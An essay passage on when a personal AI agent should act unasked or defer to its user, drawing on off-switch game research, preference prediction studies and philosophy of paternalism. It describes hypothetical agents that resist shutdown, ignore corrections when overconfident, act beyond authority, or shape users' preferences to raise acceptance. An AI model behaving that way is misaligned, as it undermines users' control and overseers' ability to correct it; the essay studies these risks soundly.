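A limit on what an agent may do comes from outside its calculation, but in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason to defer within the calculation itself. They were concerned that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once someone has turned it off.

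In their game, a robot has a plan that might help or harm a human. It can carry out the plan immediately, announce it and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is unsure what that is. She knows, and she stops the plan exactly when it would make her worse off. So if she stops the robot, it avoids a mistake, and if she lets it continue, it knows the plan is good for her.

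Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by deferring, and that it does strictly better whenever the plan might be either good or bad for her. If B and L are averages, the robot's gain from deferring is the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L. If it would otherwise have acted, deferring avoids the bad plans, a gain of (1 − p)L. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, deferring lets it carry out the good plans, a gain of pB. For the traveller, the gain is the smaller of $360 and $25, so it is $25, the same expected loss as in the earlier comparison with the cost of asking.

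The result holds only if the robot treats her decision as evidence. If it assumed the off switch was triggered at random, it would learn nothing from being stopped and would do better to follow its own best guess. The gain from deferring also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At p = 99.9%, deferring is worth 25 cents to the traveller, and almost any inconvenience from asking would outweigh that.

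### When the reason to defer fails

The game assumes that asking places no burden on the user, but in practice it does. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks for approval before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. When the burden of asking is included, the best policy is sometimes to act on a fairly confident guess, as in the example where waiting costs $30.

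Freedman and Gleave also consider a game with many rounds. Suppose the robot proposes a harmful action and the human tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot can expect to do more good by staying on and proposing something else, so it doesn't shut down. They fix this by also letting the human reply "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A travel agent needs the same distinction, since "no" to one flight may mean "find me a better one" or "leave my trip alone".

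A more serious difficulty is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, they suppose that the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

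Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile if the robot is uncertain and her decisions reflect what is good for her, but not if the robot is fairly sure and she often overrules it for no good reason.

If the traveller is woken at three in the morning, she might well say the opposite of what she would say after breakfast. Suppose she does so with probability e, whichever answer is right. With a safe seat, asking now then beats acting only if (1 − p)(1 − e)L exceeds c + peB. B matters again because a mistaken "no" loses her the whole benefit. With the earlier figures, an error rate above about 5% makes buying without asking the better choice. An agent that thinks its user is easily confused therefore has an argument for not asking her, and the argument gets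 stronger as the benefit grows.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot acting on its best estimate of an imperfect person's preferences can do better than one that obeys every order. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it obeys less often than it should and may do worse than the obedient robot. For instance, an agent that didn't know the traveller was afraid of small planes might blame sleepiness when she refused a connection. It would do better to ask an easier question, such as offering her one flight and a deadline instead of thirty flights, than to discount her answer.

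The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old, written for 1.0, or modern, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 points on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code gains 5 points on version 2.0 but loses 5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

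If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1 point. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational, the best policy has the assistant act unasked half the time, because the user's answer can't take account of what only the assistant has seen.

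In this example the assistant could tell her which type of code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave the decision entirely to the human without any loss. More limited communication can instead make it best for the assistant to defer less often. Rather than only asking the traveller "Rebook?", the agent should tell her the state of the storm, the price and the number of seats left, so that she can combine what it knows with what only she knows.

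All these models also assume that the machine and the human share the same goal. An agent whose maker earns a commission on bookings violates that assumption, however uncertain it is about her wishes. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an agent meant to serve her might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it is not certain to learn her actual preferences. For example, if the agent expects her to tap "yes" just to silence the phone, it can learn little from her answer about what she wants.

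Even when every assumption holds, the off-switch game gives the agent a reason to defer only while it is uncertain, so that reason disappears once it has learned everything it can about a person. This may be harmless if it has learned correctly. Gleave, discussing the article with Freedman, gives the example of an AI that is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are reluctant to admit to such a plain taste. Such an agent would set p close to 100% and find almost no value in asking, so only a limit on what it is permitted to do would make it wait for an answer.

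## How well can an agent predict what is good for a user?

The choice between acting and asking depends on p, the chance that the user would endorse the action, and the agent has to estimate p itself. An agent that is wrongly certain about someone's taste in ice cream does little harm, but the same mistake matters more when money is involved. Even the traveller can only predict how she would feel after each outcome, and people make such predictions with mixed success.

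### People predicting their own feelings

Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert did much of the early research, and its best-known finding is the *impact bias*: people expect events to affect their feelings more strongly, and for longer, than the events do. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reviews research in which people often know whether an event will feel good or bad, but are worse at predicting how intense the feeling will be and how long it will last. This holds for holidays, large purchases, family visits and dental appointments. *Time heals all wounds?* describes one explanation, which is that extreme cases are the easiest to remember. A speaker who imagines missing a talk may think of the worst embarrassment of her career and forget the minor ones.

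Some critics think the questionnaires create much of the bias. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports an argument by the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues that people accurately predict how they will feel about an event, and overestimate only how much it will affect their feelings in general. The traveller might say that missing the talk would make her miserable, and she might indeed feel miserable whenever she thinks about it. But if a researcher called a week later and asked how she was feeling, she would still say she was fine.

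*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* notes that studies have found the bias in forecasts about elections, football matches, break-ups and Christmas Day. But a flaw shared by all the questionnaires would also show up in all of these settings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the usual conclusion that people overestimate their future feelings too simple, because in some studies they underestimate them or forecast them accurately.

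Each side's view is compatible with trusting people to predict whether they will feel good or bad about something. An agent can therefore put more weight on the traveller's answer to "Do you want this flight?" than on her estimate of how much it matters. If she has written to a friend that missing the talk would be a catastrophe, the agent shouldn't set B, the benefit of getting her there, as high as the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

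### Relatives predicting for patients

Doctors often need someone to decide for a patient who is unconscious or too confused to choose. They usually turn to a relative, called a surrogate, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Researchers test surrogates by asking a patient which treatments she would want in hypothetical illnesses and separately asking the surrogate to guess her answers.

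Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed those wishes beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* finds a median agreement of 71% across studies. One of those studies, from 1994, did link earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy.

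*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, shows that surrogates may guess correctly in most cases without being good at predicting what individual patients want. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates guessed correctly in 96% of cases. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the surrogates scored between −0.02 and 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

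The same problem affects an agent. It can guess that a traveller who is due to give a talk wants to get there without knowing anything else about her. Personal knowledge helps it recognise the unusual speaker who would be relieved to miss the talk, and the stroke surrogates were poor at recognising such exceptions.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. The scenarios were relatively easy, which is probably why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%. Still,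 their personal knowledge of the patient gave them no advantage over a rule about Americans in general. In the traveller's case, the agent may do better to ask her husband to wake her than to ask him what she wants.

### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

That result suggested replacing the crude rule with a better one. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts the history of the *patient preference predictor*, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, and a statistical model would use the answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose, given her age, religion, occupation and similar facts.

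Critics object that statistics about people of a patient's age and religion don't express her own values, which should determine her treatment. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called the P4, a language model further trained on material from the patient, such as her social media posts. Its prediction would therefore draw on what she said herself.

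The title of a 2026 reply, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for this proposal. One reading is that the model has little evidence to use if a patient wrote nothing relevant, while a family can simply read the patient's wishes if she stated them clearly. But many people fall between these extremes. They may have left relevant remarks scattered over twenty years, which a frightened relative can't collect and weigh in an afternoon. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. It also points out that there may be no single best treatment to fall back on, because the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks.

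*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had served as surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. But the interviewees thought that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and they worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes this approach as the main alternative to deciding as the patient would have done.

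A strong argument for using a preference predictor is that nobody can ask the patient. A personal agent can usually ask its user, so the argument applies to it only when the user can't be reached in time.

### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

Researchers have now tested language models on much larger numbers of choices. A *digital twin* is a model that uses information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. The Twin-2K-500 project made twins of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the twins reached an accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. Researchers calculate such percentages by dividing a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers later, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

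That adjustment is fair, since no model can be expected to predict answers that people change. But it doesn't show how much of the score a model would get without knowing the person. To measure this, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They scored how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 gets 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins correctly predict who will answer higher than whom.

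| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation with the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model a person's answers to over 500 questions raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and the advantage over 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The extra information did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who answer 2 and 4. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while twins built from the full set of answers might predict 3 and 5. The twins rank the two people correctly, but each prediction is still off by one point, just as with the demographic model.

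The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers were more knowledgeable and more rational than those of the people they modeled, and they rated online targeting as less intrusive. An agent that used such a twin to predict whether its user would mind an unrequested action based on her email might well underestimate how much she would mind. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so the agent could serve some users worse than others without its average score showing the difference.

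Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues got no better results overall with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much more capable. A later study, *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), suggests why capability may not be enough. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time.

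Su and colleagues then had another model look for the cause of the errors. For 85% of those it checked, the interview contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so a more capable model would have had no more evidence to use. The interviews did raise the model's success at guessing people's personality types from 33% to 54%. An agent may therefore know that the traveller is cautious without knowing whether caution will lead her to take the connection or stay at home.

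An agent that reads someone's email has more text to work from than an interview would provide, but more text doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), models filled in a personality questionnaire as particular people, and giving them those people's social media posts did not consistently help. The models did worst on people with unusually high or low scores. They were older models, including GPT-4, and posts may be poorer evidence than past decisions. An agent can probably predict a traveller's next booking well from twenty earlier ones. It can predict less reliably what the traveller would want done about a storm the night before an important talk, because the traveller has never had to make that decision.

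### Being right about people and right about a person

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews earlier work and warns that a model can match a population's answers without matching those of individuals. Suppose 60% of stranded travellers would accept a connection. A model that predicts "yes" for a random 60% of them matches the population's split but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right about 60% of individuals, even though it predicts that nobody would refuse.

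The first model is better for a pollster and the second for a travel agent, but neither contains any information about the particular woman asleep upstairs. An agent without that information can still behave sensibly if it sets p at 60%, because at that level asking her is usually better than acting. It makes a mistake if it treats a plausible story about her as evidence and raises p to 95%.

### Noticing that someone needs help

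An agent has to detect that a user might need help before it can judge whether she would want a particular action. Lu and colleagues' benchmark, ProactiveBench, tests this on 233 events from people's real computer use. After each event, a model either proposes a task or proposes nothing. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, detected 98% of the cases where users needed help, but only 48% of its proposals were acceptable. A small model trained for the purpose scored highest, with 66.47% on a measure that combines needs detected with proposals accepted, but half of its proposals were still unwanted. GPT-4o-mini offered help even when users were only switching between programs.

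Allowing GPT-4o to propose up to three tasks at once raised the acceptable share to 64%. But Lu and colleagues counted a set of three as a success if any one of them was acceptable, and they did not account for the time a user would spend reading the other two.

The grader was itself a language model, trained to imitate annotators who had judged whether a user would accept each proposal, and its judgements matched theirs well. The score therefore reflects what people thought someone else would accept, and nobody checked whether the help would have benefited the user.

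More recent models do better on a different test. Xie and colleagues transcribed 100 real conversations and marked 41.9% of their 3,936 turns as moments when the main speaker needed help. Their own model helped correctly on 83.1% of those turns and stayed silent on 85.2% of the rest. Several general-purpose models did well on only one of these measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed silent on 93.4% of turns when no help was needed but helped on only 38.9% of turns when it was. Long conversations were also harder. Gemini 3 Flash's average on the two measures fell from 85.6% in the first few turns to 70.8% by about the sixtieth. Haiku and Flash are fast, cheap models, so their makers' strongest models might score higher.

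Some tests leave out the difficulty of noticing what a user will need. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 scenarios written so that a user's earlier needs made some later ones predictable. The agent prepared for those later needs in its idle time, and simulated users finished in 14.8% fewer turns. This is good evidence that preparation helps when a need is predictable, but it doesn't show how often real users' needs are predictable.

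### Rare needs and false alarms

People also need help less often in real life than in these benchmarks. An agent that checks on its user once a minute makes about 1,000 decisions in a waking day, and most of the time she needs nothing. The table applies the accuracy rates of Xie and colleagues' model (83.1% and 85.2%) to 1,000 moments, varying the share in which the user needs help.

| Moments with a real need | Needs caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
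|---|---|---|---|
| 41.9%, as in the benchmark | 348 | 86 | 80% |
| 5% | 42 | 141 | 23% |
| 1% | 8 | 147 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 148 | under 1% |

The model is equally good in every row. If the user needs help in 1% of cases, they would receive about 18 pointless alerts for each useful one. To reduce that to one pointless alert per useful one while still catching the same share of needs, the model would have to stay silent in 99.2% of the cases where the user needs no help.

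Tang and colleagues point out that when needs are rare, an agent can score well on accuracy by never doing anything. If the user needs something in 1% of moments, an agent that never acts is right 99% of the time, while the model in the table is right only 85% of the time. A benchmark with a realistic number of moments when the user needs nothing therefore has to report missed needs and false alarms separately.

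Whether 5% is too low depends on what is at stake. An alert that causes the user $5 worth of annoyance is worth sending if it has a 5% chance of saving a $400 talk, because the expected benefit is about $20. If it has the same chance of saving her $20, the expected benefit is only about $1, so it isn't worth sending. An agent that watches over someone's whole life should therefore look mainly for large problems, such as cancelled flights, and leave most small ones alone.

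### Why acceptance is a poor measure of benefit

Developers often measure acceptance instead of welfare, but a user may accept an offer that makes little difference to her. If an agent offers every Friday to submit a timesheet that she never forgets, she may accept 95% of the time and save a minute each week. If it suggests claiming refunds, she may decline four out of five suggestions because the forms are tedious, and still gain $100 from the fifth. An agent that learns from acceptance rates will favor the timesheet offers over the refund suggestions.

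Tang and colleagues add that an agent sees only the results of its own choices. It can learn when a user rejects a bad suggestion, but if it stays silent, it never finds out whether she needed help. Users can also accept suggestions often because the agent approaches people who tend to agree, or because it makes agreeing the easiest option.

An action benefits a user only if it leaves her better off than she would have been without it. An agent could correctly predict that a user is about to make a mistake and still leave her worse off, for instance by interrupting a fix she had already begun. Tang and colleagues cite research in which agents that predicted failures well succeeded less often overall once they acted on those predictions, because an intervention can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded.

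### The favour that looks best

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will, on average, overestimate that action's value, even if its estimates are right on average across all the actions it considers. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose an agent goes through the traveller's email and considers 100 possible favours, none of which would make her better or worse off. Its estimates of their value contain random errors with a standard deviation of $20. The highest estimate will typically be around $50, so the agent will choose a favour it expects to be worth about $50 to her, though it is worth nothing.

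Choosing the highest of the hundred estimates introduces a bias, even though each estimate was unbiased when the agent made it. This bias grows with the number of estimates. The top estimate would be about $31 for 10 worthless favours and $65 for 1,000. An agent that thinks of more ways to help will therefore overestimate its top choice by more, unless its estimates also improve.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what such favours are usually worth. If true values vary around their average with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the agent should keep only this fraction of an estimate's distance from the average:

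τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If favours are worth $0 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the agent's errors still have a standard deviation of $20, the fraction of the estimate to keep is 100/(100 + 400), or one fifth. An estimate of $50 then becomes $10. But to make this correction, the agent must know how large its errors usually are, and it can't learn that from whether users accept its favours.

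The errors are also likely to be larger for unfamiliar actions. If an agent can estimate the value of a seat change to within $5 but that of a career change only to within many thousands, its highest estimates will mostly concern careers. The curse therefore biases it towards the bold proposals it understands least. The traveller's rebooking is less exposed because the agent was responding to a storm, not searching her life for things to improve. The agent still faces some of the problem when it picks the best of forty replacement flights.

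### When the agent changes what the user wants

An agent that acts for someone every day can change that person's preferences, but all these ways of testing a prediction assume that the preferences stay the same while the agent predicts them. Tang and colleagues' model includes the user's goals in the state of the world that an intervention may change.

Suppose the agent always books the traveller a hotel next to the conference. At first she would have chosen the same hotel 70% of the time. After a year she has stopped looking at alternatives, has got used to the convenience, and approves 95% of the bookings. The agent's record looks better, but we can't tell from it whether the agent has learned her tastes or she has adopted its choices. If its developer trains it to maximise acceptance, both count as success. Training could then favour whatever makes users easier to please, without anyone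 intending it.

Some changes of this kind are good. The agent might suggest a night train and she might discover that she loves travelling that way. Counting only her earlier preferences would prevent the agent from ever introducing her to anything new, while counting only her later ones would justify almost any action she eventually got used to. A reasonable check is to occasionally show her the options without a recommendation or a preselected choice, and see whether she still picks the hotel by the conference. The agent could also tell her how the change came about and ask whether she is glad of it, although her answer will reflect preferences the agent helped to shape.

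Tang and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent's interventions help by having it act at some randomly chosen moments and stay silent at others, then comparing how users fare by standards the users endorse. The silent moments show what would have happened without the agent, which can't be learned from whether users accept its help. Because staying silent may withhold help from someone who needs it, they would allow such trials only where it is unclear whether intervening is better, and only with ethical approval and safeguards. A trial involving hotel bookings could meet these conditions, but one involving the last seat before a storm probably could not.

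## Is acting for a user's good without asking paternalism, and is that wrong?

Even if such trials went well and an agent proved right about the traveller's welfare in nearly every case, many philosophers would still object to its acting without asking her. The objection goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill argued that society may use power against a person only to prevent harm to others, and never simply for the person's own good.

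In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill's book. One is that people usually know their own circumstances best and care most about their own welfare, while outsiders rely on general presumptions that they easily misapply to individuals. The digital twins had much the same weakness, since they were more accurate about people in general than about any particular person. But Dworkin points out that this argument supports only a presumption against interfering, because it depends on the facts. If an agent could judge the traveller's interests better than she can, the argument would favour the agent.

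Mill's other argument is that making one's own choices is good in itself, whether or not they are wise, and better forecasting cannot answer that. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, prefers this argument and compares interference to trespass, which is a violation whatever its results. A neighbour who lets himself into your house and washes the dishes has still trespassed. On this view, an agent that takes over the traveller's decision wrongs her even if it books the flight she would have picked.

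Philosophers disagree about how serious a wrong this is. Malm (2005) quotes Feinberg's view that sovereignty is "all or nothing", so a person is entitled to control even trivial matters within her own domain. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, replies that any right can be infringed in trivial ways. The right to property covers a spare shirt button, but stealing one matters little. He considers it fanatical to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous.

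This resembles the earlier choice between treating permission as a limit and weighing the loss of a decision, k, against the benefit. Feinberg's view requires a limit, while Arneson's allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the loss. But someone who agrees with Arneson about rights could still want a limit for agents, because the agent itself estimates the benefit.

### Which unasked actions are paternalistic?

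The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Dworkin, defines an action as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and the person doing it acts only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

The agent's action can be paternalistic even though the traveller is asleep and has not refused anything. Dworkin distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against it, and a person who doesn't know what is happening neither consents nor refuses.

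It is harder to say what counts as interference. In one of Dworkin's examples, a father doubts that his son can handle money, so he leaves the son's share to another child to spend on the son's behalf. The son had no legal claim to the money, and it is difficult to name a liberty he has lost. It would be similarly difficult to say what the traveller had lost if an airline let the agent hold a seat for free. But charging her card would spend her money, and exchanging her ticket would take away the flight she chose. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. An agent that hid connecting flights from her for her own good could therefore be paternalistic even if it bought nothing.

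Arneson uses the word more narrowly, to mean essentially overriding a person's own view of what is good for her. An interference that carries out her view is therefore not paternalistic. By this definition, rebooking the traveller would not be paternalistic, because she wants to give her talk, but cancelling the trip because of her fever would be, since she has heard her doctor's advice and decided to go anyway.

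An action can also be wrong without being paternalistic. If the agent charged the traveller's card for a present for her sister, it would be spending her money without authority, but nobody would call that paternalism. The same objection applies to the seat, whichever definition of paternalism one uses.

### The unsafe bridge and the last seat

Mill himself thought that if someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

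In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg develops this example into a general standard. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts, is under no coercion or compulsion, and is not too drunk or excited to think clearly. Most choices are only partly voluntary. Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or stop them for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If the man on the bridge hears the warning and still wants to cross, others must let him, even if they think the choice is unwise. They stopped him only to learn whether the choice was really his. Philosophers call this position soft paternalism. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold the man back even after the warning.

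The sleeping traveller resembles the man on the bridge. She is relying on a plane that will probably not leave, she doesn't know this, and the last seat may be gone before anyone can tell her. Feinberg's standard gives the agent a respectable argument for intervening, but only briefly. The man's rescuer can let go of him a minute later, and the agent's closest equivalent is a refundable hold that lasts until she wakes. If she then prefers to take her chances with the direct flight, the agent has to release the seat. Exchanging her ticket would go further, like forcing the man to use a different bridge. Mill also assumed that the bridge was known to be unsafe and that there was no time to warn the man. The agent has only a forecast, and if it could have phoned her husband, it can't appeal to Mill's example.

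The fever is different because she knows about it. Feinberg writes that whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the person is to achieve her goal, how much the goal is worth to her, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. He calls the worth of the goal "intimately personal" and says this makes such risks hard for outsiders to judge. A heart patient, for example, may reasonably keep working hard at something important instead of living longer in quiet inactivity. An agent might estimate the medical risk of flying with a fever better than the traveller can, and it could point out that the video link is safer. But it is for her to judge how much being in the room matters, and she has already decided knowing the facts, so soft paternalism gives the agent no grounds for cancelling.

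### A purchase the user will probably regret

The agent's position is harder when the user has already made a choice, and probably a bad one. Suppose a man orders a $900 synthesizer at one in the morning after a few drinks, then goes to bed. His agent can see that he bought a telescope and a drone in much the same way and sold both at a loss, and it predicts with 80% confidence that he will regret the synthesizer too. The shop will cancel the order for free until 6 a.m.

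By Feinberg's standard, drink and haste make the order less than fully voluntary. But Feinberg thinks even a substantially nonvoluntary choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to judge it dangerous. A drunk man should be free to walk home along a safe street, and he might have taken the same street sober. Arneson explains that in Feinberg's later work a choice has to be "voluntary enough", and that the larger and more irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. The man can return the synthesizer within a month, so the standard is low and he probably meets it. If he were transferring $60,000 to a stranger, the standard would be much higher, and the agent would have a good argument for delaying the payment until he was sober.

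A forecast of regret is a weaker reason to intervene than one might expect. Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret it. On Feinberg's theory, the present self has the authority to decide, and other people may not overrule it on behalf of the future self. The man may well regret the synthesizer by next spring, but that wouldn't show that he didn't choose it tonight. He might even say that he likes being impulsive. Arneson notes that impulsiveness can be part of a character that a person endorses, even when things turn out badly, and he criticises soft paternalists for dismissing such people too quickly.

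Another man might hate his own late-night shopping. Dworkin distinguishes people who weigh their values wrongly from people who fail to act on their own preferences. He finds the argument for intervening much stronger with the second group, because intervening imposes no good that they reject. His example of real consent is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be released. If the man had told his agent last week to cancel anything he bought after midnight, it could cancel the synthesizer even over his protests. But he gave no such order, so the agent would only be guessing that he wanted to be stopped.

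For decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, Dworkin suggests a compulsory waiting period. He insists that each feature matters, since learning chess is also hard to reverse once a person is hooked, yet people don't need protection from it. Buying a synthesizer seems closer to learning chess than to taking the addictive drugs he has in mind. Cancelling the order might also be harder to undo than buying, for instance if this was the last one in a sale. So the agent should leave the order alone and remind the man in the morning that he can send the synthesizer back.

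### Nudges and completed actions

Such a reminder is a *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that steers a person's choice without removing options or greatly changing the incentives. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) defend nudging because some steering is unavoidable, since people's preferences are often unclear and the way options are presented affects what they choose. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that whoever arranges the options should steer people towards their own welfare while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

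Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would, to a destination the driver chooses. The test is easy to apply when people know what they want, as with a heart patient who keeps forgetting his pills and is glad of his doctor's text reminders. It also works for people who want help with their self-control. Robert Sugden, a critic of nudging, doubts that many people would admit to needing such help, but when Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70% said they had some problem with self-control.

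The test gives no clear answer when the nudge itself creates the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, a woman prefers a cheap health plan when it is her default, but would prefer an expensive one if that were her default. She judges herself better off either way. Sunstein accepts that the person designing the default must then look directly at her welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Sugden objects that appealing to people's hidden preferences is simply paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied being mildly paternalistic, and that the test is meant to limit what they may do on paternalistic grounds.

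The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses critics' complaints that some nudges work without people noticing them and some exploit poor reasoning, such as the habit of sticking with whatever is already in place. An agent would be open to both complaints if it listed an expensive flight first and relied on a sleepy user to tap it.

Even if nudging is defensible, the same defence doesn't justify buying the traveller a ticket without asking. An agent that shows her a list of flights has to put one first, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, but it doesn't have to buy a ticket. A nudge also comes before the choice, so she can ignore the top flight and pick another. If the agent has already bought a ticket, she hasn't chosen at all, and she can only try to cancel it if she notices in time.

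Automatic enrolment is harder to tell apart from a completed action. Sunstein describes a professor who always meant to join her university's pension plan and never got round to it. The university then enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, and she was very glad. The university took money from her salary because she did nothing, but an agent could book a refundable seat for the traveller on the same grounds only if she, like the professor, knew about the arrangement and could refuse it. If the agent had told her at nine in the evening, while she was awake, that it would book the seat if the storm got worse and she didn't object, the booking would have been a *default*, the outcome that takes effect if a person makes no choice. If it books the same seat at three in the morning without having told her, she can't refuse until after she has paid. Defaults have difficulties of their own, since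 many people never change them.

### Choosing not to choose

Some people would rather not be asked. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) argues that overriding someone's wish not to choose may be paternalistic. A woman who tells her agent to handle her travel and stop bothering her has decided how to use her attention. An agent that keeps sending her lists of flights because choosing is good for her is not respecting that decision. Sunstein thinks that whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on how burdensome the decisions are and how harmful mistakes would be. Roughly the same two quantities determined whether to ask or act in the earlier calculations.

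This is a good reply to anyone who thinks asking is always the respectful option. It applies to the traveller only if she has chosen not to choose, and she might seem to have done so by getting an agent. Meta and OpenAI both advertise agents that take the initiative or are always on, so a buyer has little reason to complain if hers acts without being told.

But people who hire someone hand over only the decisions they could reasonably expect to go with the job. A man who hires a gardener has chosen not to decide which weeds to pull. If the gardener also fells the oak tree, the man won't accept that he chose this by hiring him. By getting an agent, the traveller has probably left it to decide which emails to show her first and which weather warnings to watch. But an advertisement promising help with her goals gives her no warning that the agent might buy plane tickets at night, and she gave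 it her card to pay for things she ordered.

She could hand over much more if she wanted to. Arneson notes that on Feinberg's view people may give up almost any of their rights over their own affairs, including their future affairs, if they do so voluntarily. Mill held that people may not sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin thinks the main reason for that exception is to preserve their freedom to make later choices. Letting an agent handle all of her travel is far less serious than slavery, but the same reason suggests that she should always be able to take the job back.

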